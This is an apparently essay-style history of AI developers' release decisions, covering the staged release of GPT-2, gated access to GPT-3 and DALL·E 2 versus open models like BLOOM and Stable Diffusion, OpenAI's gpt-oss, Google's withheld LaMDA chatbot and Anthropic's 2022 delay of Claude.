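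Grover was the first well-known counterpart to GPT-2. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues presented it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* in May 2019, three months after OpenAI's announcement. They built it to write and detect fake news articles, in three sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest took two weeks to train. Human raters gave propaganda rewritten by Grover a trustworthiness score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

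NVIDIA then used 512 chips to train a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2 had. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes a way of splitting a model across many chips when it is too big for the memory of one. On the LAMBADA test, NVIDIA's model predicted the missing word correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-2. Its training data included a reconstruction of the web pages OpenAI had used and the news articles the Grover team had collected. NVIDIA published its training code too.

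OpenAI did not name the larger models that others had released by November, but Salesforce's CTRL and Google's T5 both fit the description.

### Did withholding GPT-2 slow down the defence?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Many thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking publicity. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science.

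Cohen objected more specifically, in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. The best evidence for this came from Grover. Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 of Grover's articles. The detector built from Grover itself told human and machine writing apart 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best of the others. If the strongest generator is also the strongest detector, withholding it deprives defenders of their best means of detection.

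OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its November detector was based on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text, not write it, and recognised GPT-2's output more accurately than a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Building such a detector requires samples of the generator's writing but not its weights. In May, OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2, including the versions it was withholding.

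Published samples help less against someone who has retrained the model. When the Middlebury researchers tried Grover's detector on their extremist versions of GPT-2, it missed most of the machine-written text. Researchers need the weights to make and study such versions. Cohen was therefore right about one important kind of research, since a propagandist would probably retrain the model. OpenAI's partners could do this work during the delay, but other researchers had to use the smaller versions of GPT-2 or build their own models.

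OpenAI's defence of the delay had more to do with later models than with GPT-2. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many precedents for handling high-stakes research and would have to create them because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare around it.

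The precedent influenced later proposals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. OpenAI's partners had reason for this fear, because their agreements required OpenAI's approval before publication.

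A rehearsal can also make later warnings less credible if the first one turns out to be exaggerated. Clark came to think that the company had run too few experiments to justify its list of misuses. OpenAI had tested synthetic news against real news, for example, but had offered no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

### Who gained from the delay

Other developers advanced between February and November, and NVIDIA's model overtook GPT-2. But Shoeybi and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's model, would very probably have built it even if OpenAI had released everything in February. They were trying to train models too large for existing hardware, and having GPT-2's weights would not have solved that problem.

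OpenAI's restraint prompted the Brown students to rebuild GPT-2. They gave the missing release as their reason, and they wanted to show how easily others could do the same. This was hardly exploitation, since they only reached the point where OpenAI had been in February and gained some attention but no lead. They did undermine the purpose of the restraint, because anyone who wanted a full-size model to misuse could now download one. The computing time Google gave the students is weak evidence of its intentions towards OpenAI, since it gave computing time to many researchers and the students stressed that it had not endorsed their views.

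Clark suspects that the slow release also led more people to build and publish models like GPT-2, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. His opinion deserves some weight, since he helped to make the decision he is criticising. But of his three examples, only the Brown model fits well. Zellers and colleagues held back the largest version of Grover, and Salesforce designed CTRL to give users more control over the text and published it with an analysis of the social effects of such models. OpenAI's announcement did affect Grover in another way, as its makers thanked the company for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation.

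OpenAI lost goodwill among academics and the power to decide when a full-size model became public. It kept its research lead despite the delay, because its staff could use GPT-2 throughout, and it followed with the far larger GPT-3 in 2020. It also lost no customers, since it was not yet selling access to its language models.

OpenAI also kept to its plan, so the episode does not fit the ratchet theory. Replication still influenced its decisions. When it released the second version in May, it said this was partly because many others could already train something similar. By November, Solaiman and colleagues thought secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results.

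### Developers who held back too

Several developers at least partly matched OpenAI's restraint. The Grover team released its smaller models to everyone and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied for it. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers said OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired this approach. But he was not satisfied with it, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and another group with a larger model might choose completely different rules.

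Hugging Face, then mainly a developer of language software, kept some of its larger models private. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this was no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Salesforce published CTRL, but first tried out a review process based on the work of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups that was drawing up publication norms with OpenAI.

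Most of these developers acted within months of OpenAI and gave similar reasons, so they were probably following its example. But they gave up little, because they were withholding research models rather than products with paying customers. AI21's choice also suggests that this imitation has a limit, because a company that bases its release decisions on what is already public has less reason to hold back each time the leader releases a larger model.

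Partial matching could even help others undo the restraint, as Grover's published code did at Brown. A leak can end restraint even faster. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that sharing a model with more partners raises the risk of an early release through hacks or leaks. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it only through a hosted service. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

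## How open releases overtook gated access to GPT-3 and image generators

OpenAI replaced staged release with gated access for GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and from 11 June 2020 approved customers could use it through an API while its weights stayed private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. The company needed revenue, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and an API let OpenAI cut off a customer's access, which it could not do once the weights were public. Staff reviewed each application built on the API before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse.

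A gate like this prevents misuse only while the gated model is the easiest way to get the ability. Suppose OpenAI turns away a spammer who wants fluent text. If he can download a model that writes well enough, the refusal only delays him by an afternoon. OpenAI still pays its reviewers and loses honest customers who would rather not wait, and the spam goes out anyway. The gate then mostly protects OpenAI's reputation, since nobody can blame its model for the spam. The downloadable model only has to do what the spammer wants and be cheap enough for him to run. Open text models took about two years to come near GPT-3, and the largest remained hard to run, while open image generators came near the gated ones in less than five months.

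### Open counterparts to GPT-3

Far more people wanted access to GPT-3 than OpenAI gave it to. When OpenAI announced in September 2020 that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, it also reported tens of thousands of applications for the API. That July, Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In EleutherAI's account of its first year, one engineer who joined described himself as one of the "salty people" still without access to OpenAI's API.

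EleutherAI released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June. GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size and as Curie, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's API. EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February 2022 and was only about a ninth the size of the full GPT-3. OpenAI had already ended the waiting list for its API on 18 November 2021.

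Meta produced the first full-size counterpart to GPT-3 in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. Meta restricted the largest to researchers, who had to request access. That model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, but on average it fell behind when the prompt included some. Ben Cottier counted OPT as a successful replication in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, but later wrote in a comment on his report that he probably would not do so again.

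BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, came out on 12 July 2022, and anyone could download it. Its licence forbids 13 kinds of harmful use (*BLOOM*, 2022), but a licence does little to stop someone who has decided to break the rules. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that producing 150 million words in a day would cost $240 with a privately run copy of BLOOM and $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But running the copy took skill and several expensive chips, and Cottier thought that only hundreds to thousands of people could run a model of this size. As late as November 2022, he was 90 per cent confident that no model available for immediate download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

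### Whether the gate caused the open models, or they ended the gate

EleutherAI existed partly because OpenAI refused to release GPT-3. EleutherAI's executive director, Biderman, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the founders felt "the non-release of the technology stifled innovation" and research on the models' limitations and biases, so they trained their own models. Meta's researchers likewise complained that restricted access had held back work on bias and toxicity. In Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), the makers of BLOOM said they wanted to "change this status quo".

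EleutherAI's volunteers also argued that restricting access to GPT-3 was pointless. In *Why release a large language model*, they said OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". They added that safety researchers needed the weights to study how such models worked, and that a company could put a model behind a paid API with little sacrifice and claim to have made the world safer. But the group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

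EleutherAI showed little of a competitor's urgency to fill a gap. Its members recalled starting partly because they had little else to do during the pandemic, and they left the finished GPT-Neo models in storage for months before publishing them. CoreWeave, the cloud company that offered them chips, had a more commercial interest. Biderman wrote to the group that the company was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

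The open releases did not end OpenAI's lead. DeepMind overtook GPT-3 with Gopher, a model it had built by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it did not need an open copy to do so. Cottier concluded that the leading laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power, and had lacked only the insight that scaling up a language model would be so useful. OpenAI's paper gave them that insight. In a companion essay, *Publication decisions for large language models*, he called the open releases an explicit reaction to other developers' secrecy, but he doubted that open training code released after such a delay would speed up the top developers' next models by more than a month.

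When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, it attributed the decision to its progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It did not mention competitors. The timing partly supports this account, since OpenAI opened access about six months before OPT and eight before BLOOM, when the best open model matched only OpenAI's smaller ones. If a rival did hurry the decision, it was more likely AI21 Labs than EleutherAI, because customers tired of waiting could switch to AI21's API without having to run a model themselves. AI21 had launched the API in August 2021 with a model slightly larger than GPT-3 and a free entry tier open to anyone who signed up.

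### Image generators in 2022

Open releases overtook gated access much faster than they had with GPT-3 when it came to image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. Two versions of OpenAI's post on the end of the DALL·E 2 waiting list give different months. The table uses the months in the archived version, OpenAI (2022).

| Date in 2022 | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 and opened a preview to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
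| May | OpenAI began admitting 1,000 people a week |
| 23 May | Google presented Imagen but released neither the model nor a demonstration |
| 22 June | Google presented a second generator, Parti, and withheld that too |
| 12 July | Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, opened its beta to everyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI started a paid beta and began inviting a million people from the waiting list |
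| 10 August | Stability AI, a London start-up, offered Stable Diffusion's weights to about 1,000 researchers |
| 22 August | Stability AI published the weights |
| 28 September | OpenAI ended the waiting list |

Google was the most cautious of these companies. It said people could misuse Imagen, and that the model had been trained on largely unfiltered web data containing pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes. In Google's own tests, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing people at work. Google raised similar concerns about Parti, added the risk of realistic disinformation, and said it would not release the model without further safeguards. These concerns seem to have been at least partly sincere. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told Cottier that her managers were "genuinely worried" about generative models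 falling into the wrong hands.

Midjourney kept its weights private and ran the model on its own machines, so it could still block requests and ban users. Its open beta gave impatient OpenAI customers an alternative, which threatened the commercial value of OpenAI's gated access but did not defeat its safety purpose.

Stable Diffusion defeated both. Its makers "released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good home computer could run it. Users could adjust or switch off its filter for unwanted images. The weights had leaked shortly before the official release, despite an application form for researchers that was meant to prevent this, but the leak made little difference.

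### What Stability AI wanted, and what OpenAI did next

In a tweet quoted in PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, presented Stable Diffusion's release as the first of a series that would "activate the creative potential of humanity". In a podcast interview that November, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, he said it made no sense for such powerful technology to be "controlled by big companies" and called open models a great business model. The company planned to adapt them for customers such as film studios. It had announced $101 million in funding in October.

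Stability AI came closer to exploiting restraint than EleutherAI did, because it won users and investors by offering what OpenAI and Google withheld. But its course was largely set before DALL·E 2 appeared. Mostaque said the company had properly got going about a year before the interview, which would be late 2021, and that he had been funding open-source art models without expecting such quality until 2023. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also acknowledged that the model built on earlier research by its two lead developers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser. However, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew report that Stability AI confirmed DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration. Seeing that DALL·E 2 worked may have encouraged Stability AI, but the waiting list mainly gave it a selling point.

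OpenAI removed the DALL·E waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) said that real use had helped the company strengthen its filters and detect misuse, an approach OpenAI called iterative deployment and later made into a doctrine. Again it did not mention rivals. OpenAI had been letting in more people since May and had sent invitations to a million people a month before Stability AI published anything, so it would probably have opened fully before long anyway. Competition may well have brought the date forward, because people kept waiting for DALL·E could use Midjourney or Stable Diffusion the same day. The growth in DALL·E's user numbers suggests how many people OpenAI might have lost. It had more than 1.5 million users when the waitlist ended and more than 3 million by 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now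 available in public beta* (2022).

OpenAI dropped only the waiting list for DALL·E 2. It kept the restrictions that controlled misuse, which were the private weights and the filters. Google waited longer and offered Imagen to cloud customers about a year after announcing it.

### Harm from the open image models

Casper and colleagues compared DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion within months of the release. They knew of no clearly successful attempt to get particularly offensive pictures out of DALL·E 2, and had seen users complain of being banned for trying. People were already using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography, and anyone could retrain it on three to five photographs of a specific person. Reddit had closed several forums devoted to AI pornography under its rules against intimate images made without consent.

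The closures show that people were sharing such images, but not how many victims there were. Fake pornography was also an old problem, and by one estimate it already made up 96 per cent of deepfake videos online. Better evidence of a new harm came in October 2023, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

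Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible, because it proved that such a generator was possible and published much of its method. They think abusive image generators were probably inevitable, but that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. OpenAI could not have delayed them as long as Casper and colleagues suggest, given how much progress Rombach and Esser had made without its help. Stability AI had more control over the timing. It could have sold access to Stable Diffusion through its own website and kept the weights private, at least until it had a filter that users could not remove.

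### OpenAI's delayed open-weight model

By 2025 OpenAI was itself preparing to publish the weights of a language model, which it had not done since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in June, saying his researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July he postponed it again, without setting a new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

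Earlier that day the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. Moonshot could not have been reacting to the delay, which Altman had yet to announce, and it must have trained the model months before, so it overtook OpenAI without exploiting its restraint. Since Kimi K2 came out first, OpenAI may have delayed its own model because it looked weak by comparison. There is no public evidence for that, and the delay was too short for OpenAI to train a replacement from scratch.

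OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. Willison called them "really good" the same day. To estimate the worst others could do with the weights, OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, and that in biology it added little to what people could already do with other companies' open models.

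The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as AI21's reasoning in 2019, because the test gets easier to pass whenever another company publishes a strong model. If every developer relies on it, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest, and small additions can accumulate into a large one.

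## Google's unreleased LaMDA chatbot and the researchers who left

While OpenAI kept GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 behind waiting lists, Google had a chatbot that outsiders could not use at all. From 2020, some of its makers repeatedly asked the company to let the public try it. Google refused until ChatGPT showed how many people wanted such a product. By then the two researchers who pushed hardest for a release had left to start their own company, and in 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back.

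### From Meena to LaMDA

The chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns. Google first described it, under the name Meena, in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes Meena as a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

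Google collected about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots, and crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second measure was necessary because a program that answered only "I don't know" and "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time. Meena averaged 79 per cent across the two measures, compared with 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for the best of the older chatbots. The workers did not judge whether replies were true, so a chatbot that fluently invented facts could still score well.

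The announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), said Google was not offering a public demonstration because it still had to deal with safety and bias. It added that Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months.

The fullest account of what happened next is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, published in March 2023, which relies heavily on unnamed insiders. The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the seven principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military drone project.

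Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project. In an internal memo, he predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and made it about fifty times larger.

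Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, a voice service with more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team tried using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not let the public use it. In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

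When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and that November incorporated Character Technologies, the start-up that makes Character.AI.

### From a test app to Bard

Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told Fox Business that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference but dropped the idea when his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired Lemoine for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, so he is not a neutral source and may overstate his own part in the decision.

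That May, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying LaMDA under tight limits. It opened to small groups of American Android users in August, as Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported. The app offered three guided activities. Users could name a place and explore it in their imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk to it about dogs.

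In early November, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible to let people generate material in bulk without controls. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later.

At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for some time. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more, because people had to be able to trust its answers, according to Newsio (2022). Dean said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reported. He also said Google wanted to put its language models into real products.

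On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that used LaMDA's technology. The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Both companies' first demonstrations contained factual errors. Mollman (2023) described one of Google's demonstrations as "demoralizing" for employees. They questioned Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting on 2 March, and Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

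### Why Google held back

The people involved give different reasons for Google's refusals, not all of which would count as safety restraint. Google's official reason was its AI principles. When it presented LaMDA in 2021, it said the most important question about its technologies was whether they complied with those principles, and it named bias, hateful speech and misleading information as risks (Google's *LaMDA*). It had cited safety and bias when it withheld Meena the year before, so these concerns predate ChatGPT and were not invented later to excuse Google's late start.

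Its tests of LaMDA suggest that they were justified. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how Google tried to make the chatbot safer and more accurate:

1. Crowd workers talked to LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke it, and marked replies that broke safety rules derived from the AI principles.
2. Google used these labels to train LaMDA to score its own replies. For each turn it drafted several, discarded those with low safety scores and kept the best of the rest.
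3. Google also taught it to look up facts with a search tool and correct its draft before answering.

In one test, LaMDA drafted a reply suggesting that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró had been working for more than fifty years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. After a search, the chatbot replaced the claim with a correct statement about Gascoigne's earlier interest in Japanese flower arrangement. Even with the search tool, known sources supported only 73.2 per cent of the replies that made factual claims. LaMDA also remained far below the crowd workers' standard on safety.

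Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA and then complaining about the request. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. The dispute makes Google's stated concern for safety less convincing because it suggests that executives also worried about bad publicity, but it does not prove that they were insincere about LaMDA.

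The same test results also support the explanation that Google held LaMDA back because of its quality. A Google spokesman told Fox Business that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. If that was the main reason, Google was doing what any company does with an unfinished product, which hardly counts as restraint. However, quality and safety are hard to separate in a chatbot, because a false answer to a medical question is both a defect and a danger.

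Reputation was the reason Google's leaders stressed most at the December meeting. Dean compared Google with a small start-up. A false answer misleads its reader just as badly whichever company provides it, but Google has more to lose. Dean and Pichai were defending trust in Google, which is mainly a business interest, though there is a respectable version of their argument, since billions of people use Google's search engine and a faulty product could mislead far more of them than a start-up's could.

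Nemade also thought the main obstacles were bad publicity and the memory of Tay, he told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users goaded it into praising Hitler. It probably did the public little lasting harm but embarrassed Microsoft badly, so the executives who remembered it were probably more worried about their company than its users.

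Employees and outside observers also suspected that Google was protecting its advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search ads. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on ads. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* reported that Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, made this argument in December 2022. According to ITC.ua, Mustafa Suleyman, who worked on LaMDA at Google, later recalled that about half the people involved were ready to launch and the other half worried about safety and the search business. If advertising was the main reason Google held LaMDA back, the company was protecting an existing product and describing that as caution.

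Advertising can hardly be the only reason Google withheld LaMDA, though, because the company also withheld Imagen, its image generator, which did not compete with search. Google's principles and its fear of embarrassment explain both decisions.

Concern for its reputation explains the timing of Google's decision to give Bard to testers, but a fixed safety standard does not. Google's principles had not changed between December and February, and its chatbot still made things up. Google said that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products and that, given the public excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. TheWrap had predicted in December that ChatGPT would take the criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google and teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. Once that had happened, Google risked less embarrassment if it released a faulty chatbot,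 and the risk of embarrassment from not having one had grown.

Executives who sincerely feared harm might also have released LaMDA once ChatGPT was available, since withholding it then protected people less. Safety was probably one of Google's reasons for holding LaMDA back, but concern about its reputation fits its conduct both before and after ChatGPT's release.

### What the researchers took with them

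Withholding a model can help competitors that never see it, because the researchers who built it can leave. Researchers who have spent years on a chatbot want people to use it. If their employer won't release it, they can take what they have learned to a company that will release one, or start their own. Google published a detailed paper on LaMDA in January 2022, but Shazeer and De Freitas also knew from experience which methods had failed and how to run a project of that size.

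The evidence for the first step, that Google's restraint led the two men to leave, is unusually good. Both told colleagues they were frustrated that Google had not released the chatbot to the public. Shazeer later said in an interview that they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Pichai tried to keep them, and the only thing he would not offer was a promise to release LaMDA, which suggests that such a promise might have changed their minds. They could still have left for other reasons, including the money available to founders with their record.

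Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and let people create and talk to chatbots that imitated Socrates, a psychologist or anyone else they chose. By March 2023 the company had raised more than $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur. It came close to exploiting Google's restraint, because it might never have existed if Google had released LaMDA, and it attracted investors and users with the kind of product Google had withheld. But it took little from Google, because its chatbots were mostly for entertainment and Google was not offering anything similar.

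Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* quotes a newspaper report, based on people familiar with the deal, that Character.AI had begun to flounder by the time Google stepped in. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion, formally for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Shazeer, De Freitas and 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees moved to Google DeepMind to work on Gemini. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reported that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, and that Character.AI stopped developing its own models in favour of open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

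Insiders said that getting Shazeer and his senior colleagues back was the largest factor in the $2.7 billion price, according to Quartz. But the price also included the return on other people's investment in Character.AI, and Google was bidding in a market for AI researchers that ChatGPT had transformed. The harm Google's caution did to it is better measured by the almost three years it went without two of its leading chatbot researchers, during which its rivals released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, and his example may make it harder for employers to keep researchers whose best work they withhold.

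Suleyman left for similar reasons, frustrated that Google would not launch LaMDA, which he called "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to Windows Central. He co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and assembled 22,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, but the company released its chatbot after OpenAI had taken the lead. He told an interviewer quoted by ITPro that "all bets were off" by then. Microsoft hired him in early 2024. Both start-ups show that frustrated researchers can quickly raise money and build a product, but neither overtook Google.

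### Whether OpenAI took advantage of Google's absence

OpenAI overtook Google, and it knew that Google had a chatbot. Adiwardana and Luong thanked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for commenting on a draft of the Meena paper, so he had read about the project before the public did. Google withheld LaMDA as a product, but it published much of how the model was built in a paper that appeared ten months before ChatGPT. The LaMDA paper gave the model's size (137 billion parameters), the amount of training text (1.56 trillion words), and the pretraining time (about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's chips).

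Knowing that Google had left a gap does not show that OpenAI rushed to fill it. OpenAI had been selling access to its language models since 2020, and MIT Technology Review (2023) described ChatGPT as the most polished in a series that went back years. Its makers also did not act as if they had spotted an easy opportunity. Liam Fedus, one of them, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that there had been so many earlier attempts at a general chatbot that he "knew the odds were stacked against us", though a private test had given the team some confidence. The team was surprised by how many people used ChatGPT.

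This is only moderate evidence, since a company can try to get ahead of a competitor without expecting a huge success. But nothing public shows that OpenAI changed its plans because Google was holding LaMDA back, so OpenAI appears to have overtaken Google rather than exploited its restraint. OpenAI still benefited, because ChatGPT had no Google chatbot to compete with in its first months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December 2025 that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025).

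OpenAI probably gained more from Google's published research. Every GPT model is based on the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has said that OpenAI also benefited from "our people like Ilya", but Ilya Sutskever left Google for OpenAI years before Google built Meena, so his move had nothing to do with Google's refusal to release a chatbot.

### What Google's leaders concluded

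Brin has been the most critical of the company. In September 2024 he said that Google had been "too timid to deploy" language models, as Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'* reported. At Stanford in December 2025 he said that it had "messed up" in two ways. Google had been too scared to offer people chatbots because they "say dumb things", and it had not taken the transformer seriously enough or spent enough on computing power after publishing it (Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025)). Only the first mistake was restraint. Google could have kept LaMDA private and still trained larger models, so caution about releases does not fully explain why it fell behind.

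Pichai defends the decision not to release LaMDA. He said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that in 2022 it was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said ChatGPT's arrival excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". In 2023, he had described ChatGPT as a sign that the public was ready for such technology, according to OnMSFT. Shazeer told a podcast that year that Google could have launched much of the technology years earlier, Business Insider (2023) reported. They may both be right, since people would have enjoyed using Google's chatbot but could not have relied on it, which was also true of ChatGPT.

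Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept withholding the technology if OpenAI had not pressured it to act. He saw the early refusals himself but stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so his account is weaker evidence of Google's plans for 2022. Lemoine says Google considered a release in May 2022, which supports Pichai's claim that Google would have launched a few months later anyway, but Google did not go through with it. No dated plan for a later launch has become public, so Pichai's estimate of a few months is a guess.

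Whichever of them is right about the date, Google's conduct fits the ratchet theory better than OpenAI's conduct with GPT-2. Google fell behind in public, reportedly declared a "code red", and relaxed its conditions for release within weeks. Business Insider (2024) reported that Pichai also put more resources into AI and brought Google's founders back to help with products.

By 2026 Google was again among the developers of the most capable models. After merging its two AI laboratories, it had released Gemini 2.5 by October 2025, when Pichai said that Gemini 3.0 would follow before the end of the year. Brin attributed the recovery to what Google had built long before ChatGPT: its neural-network research, its data centres, and the AI chips it had been designing for about twelve years. Google still had all of these after holding back LaMDA, and had mostly lost the chance to be the company whose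 chatbot people tried first.

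## Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic, like Google, had a private chatbot in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that year and decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race to build more powerful models. OpenAI started such a race in November by releasing ChatGPT. According to people familiar with the decision, OpenAI launched when it did because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic helped start the race it wanted to avoid, even though it had not released Claude.

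### How long Anthropic waited

Anthropic described the delay in its strategy essay *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The delay fitted Anthropic's wider policy of generally not publishing research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. The company also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

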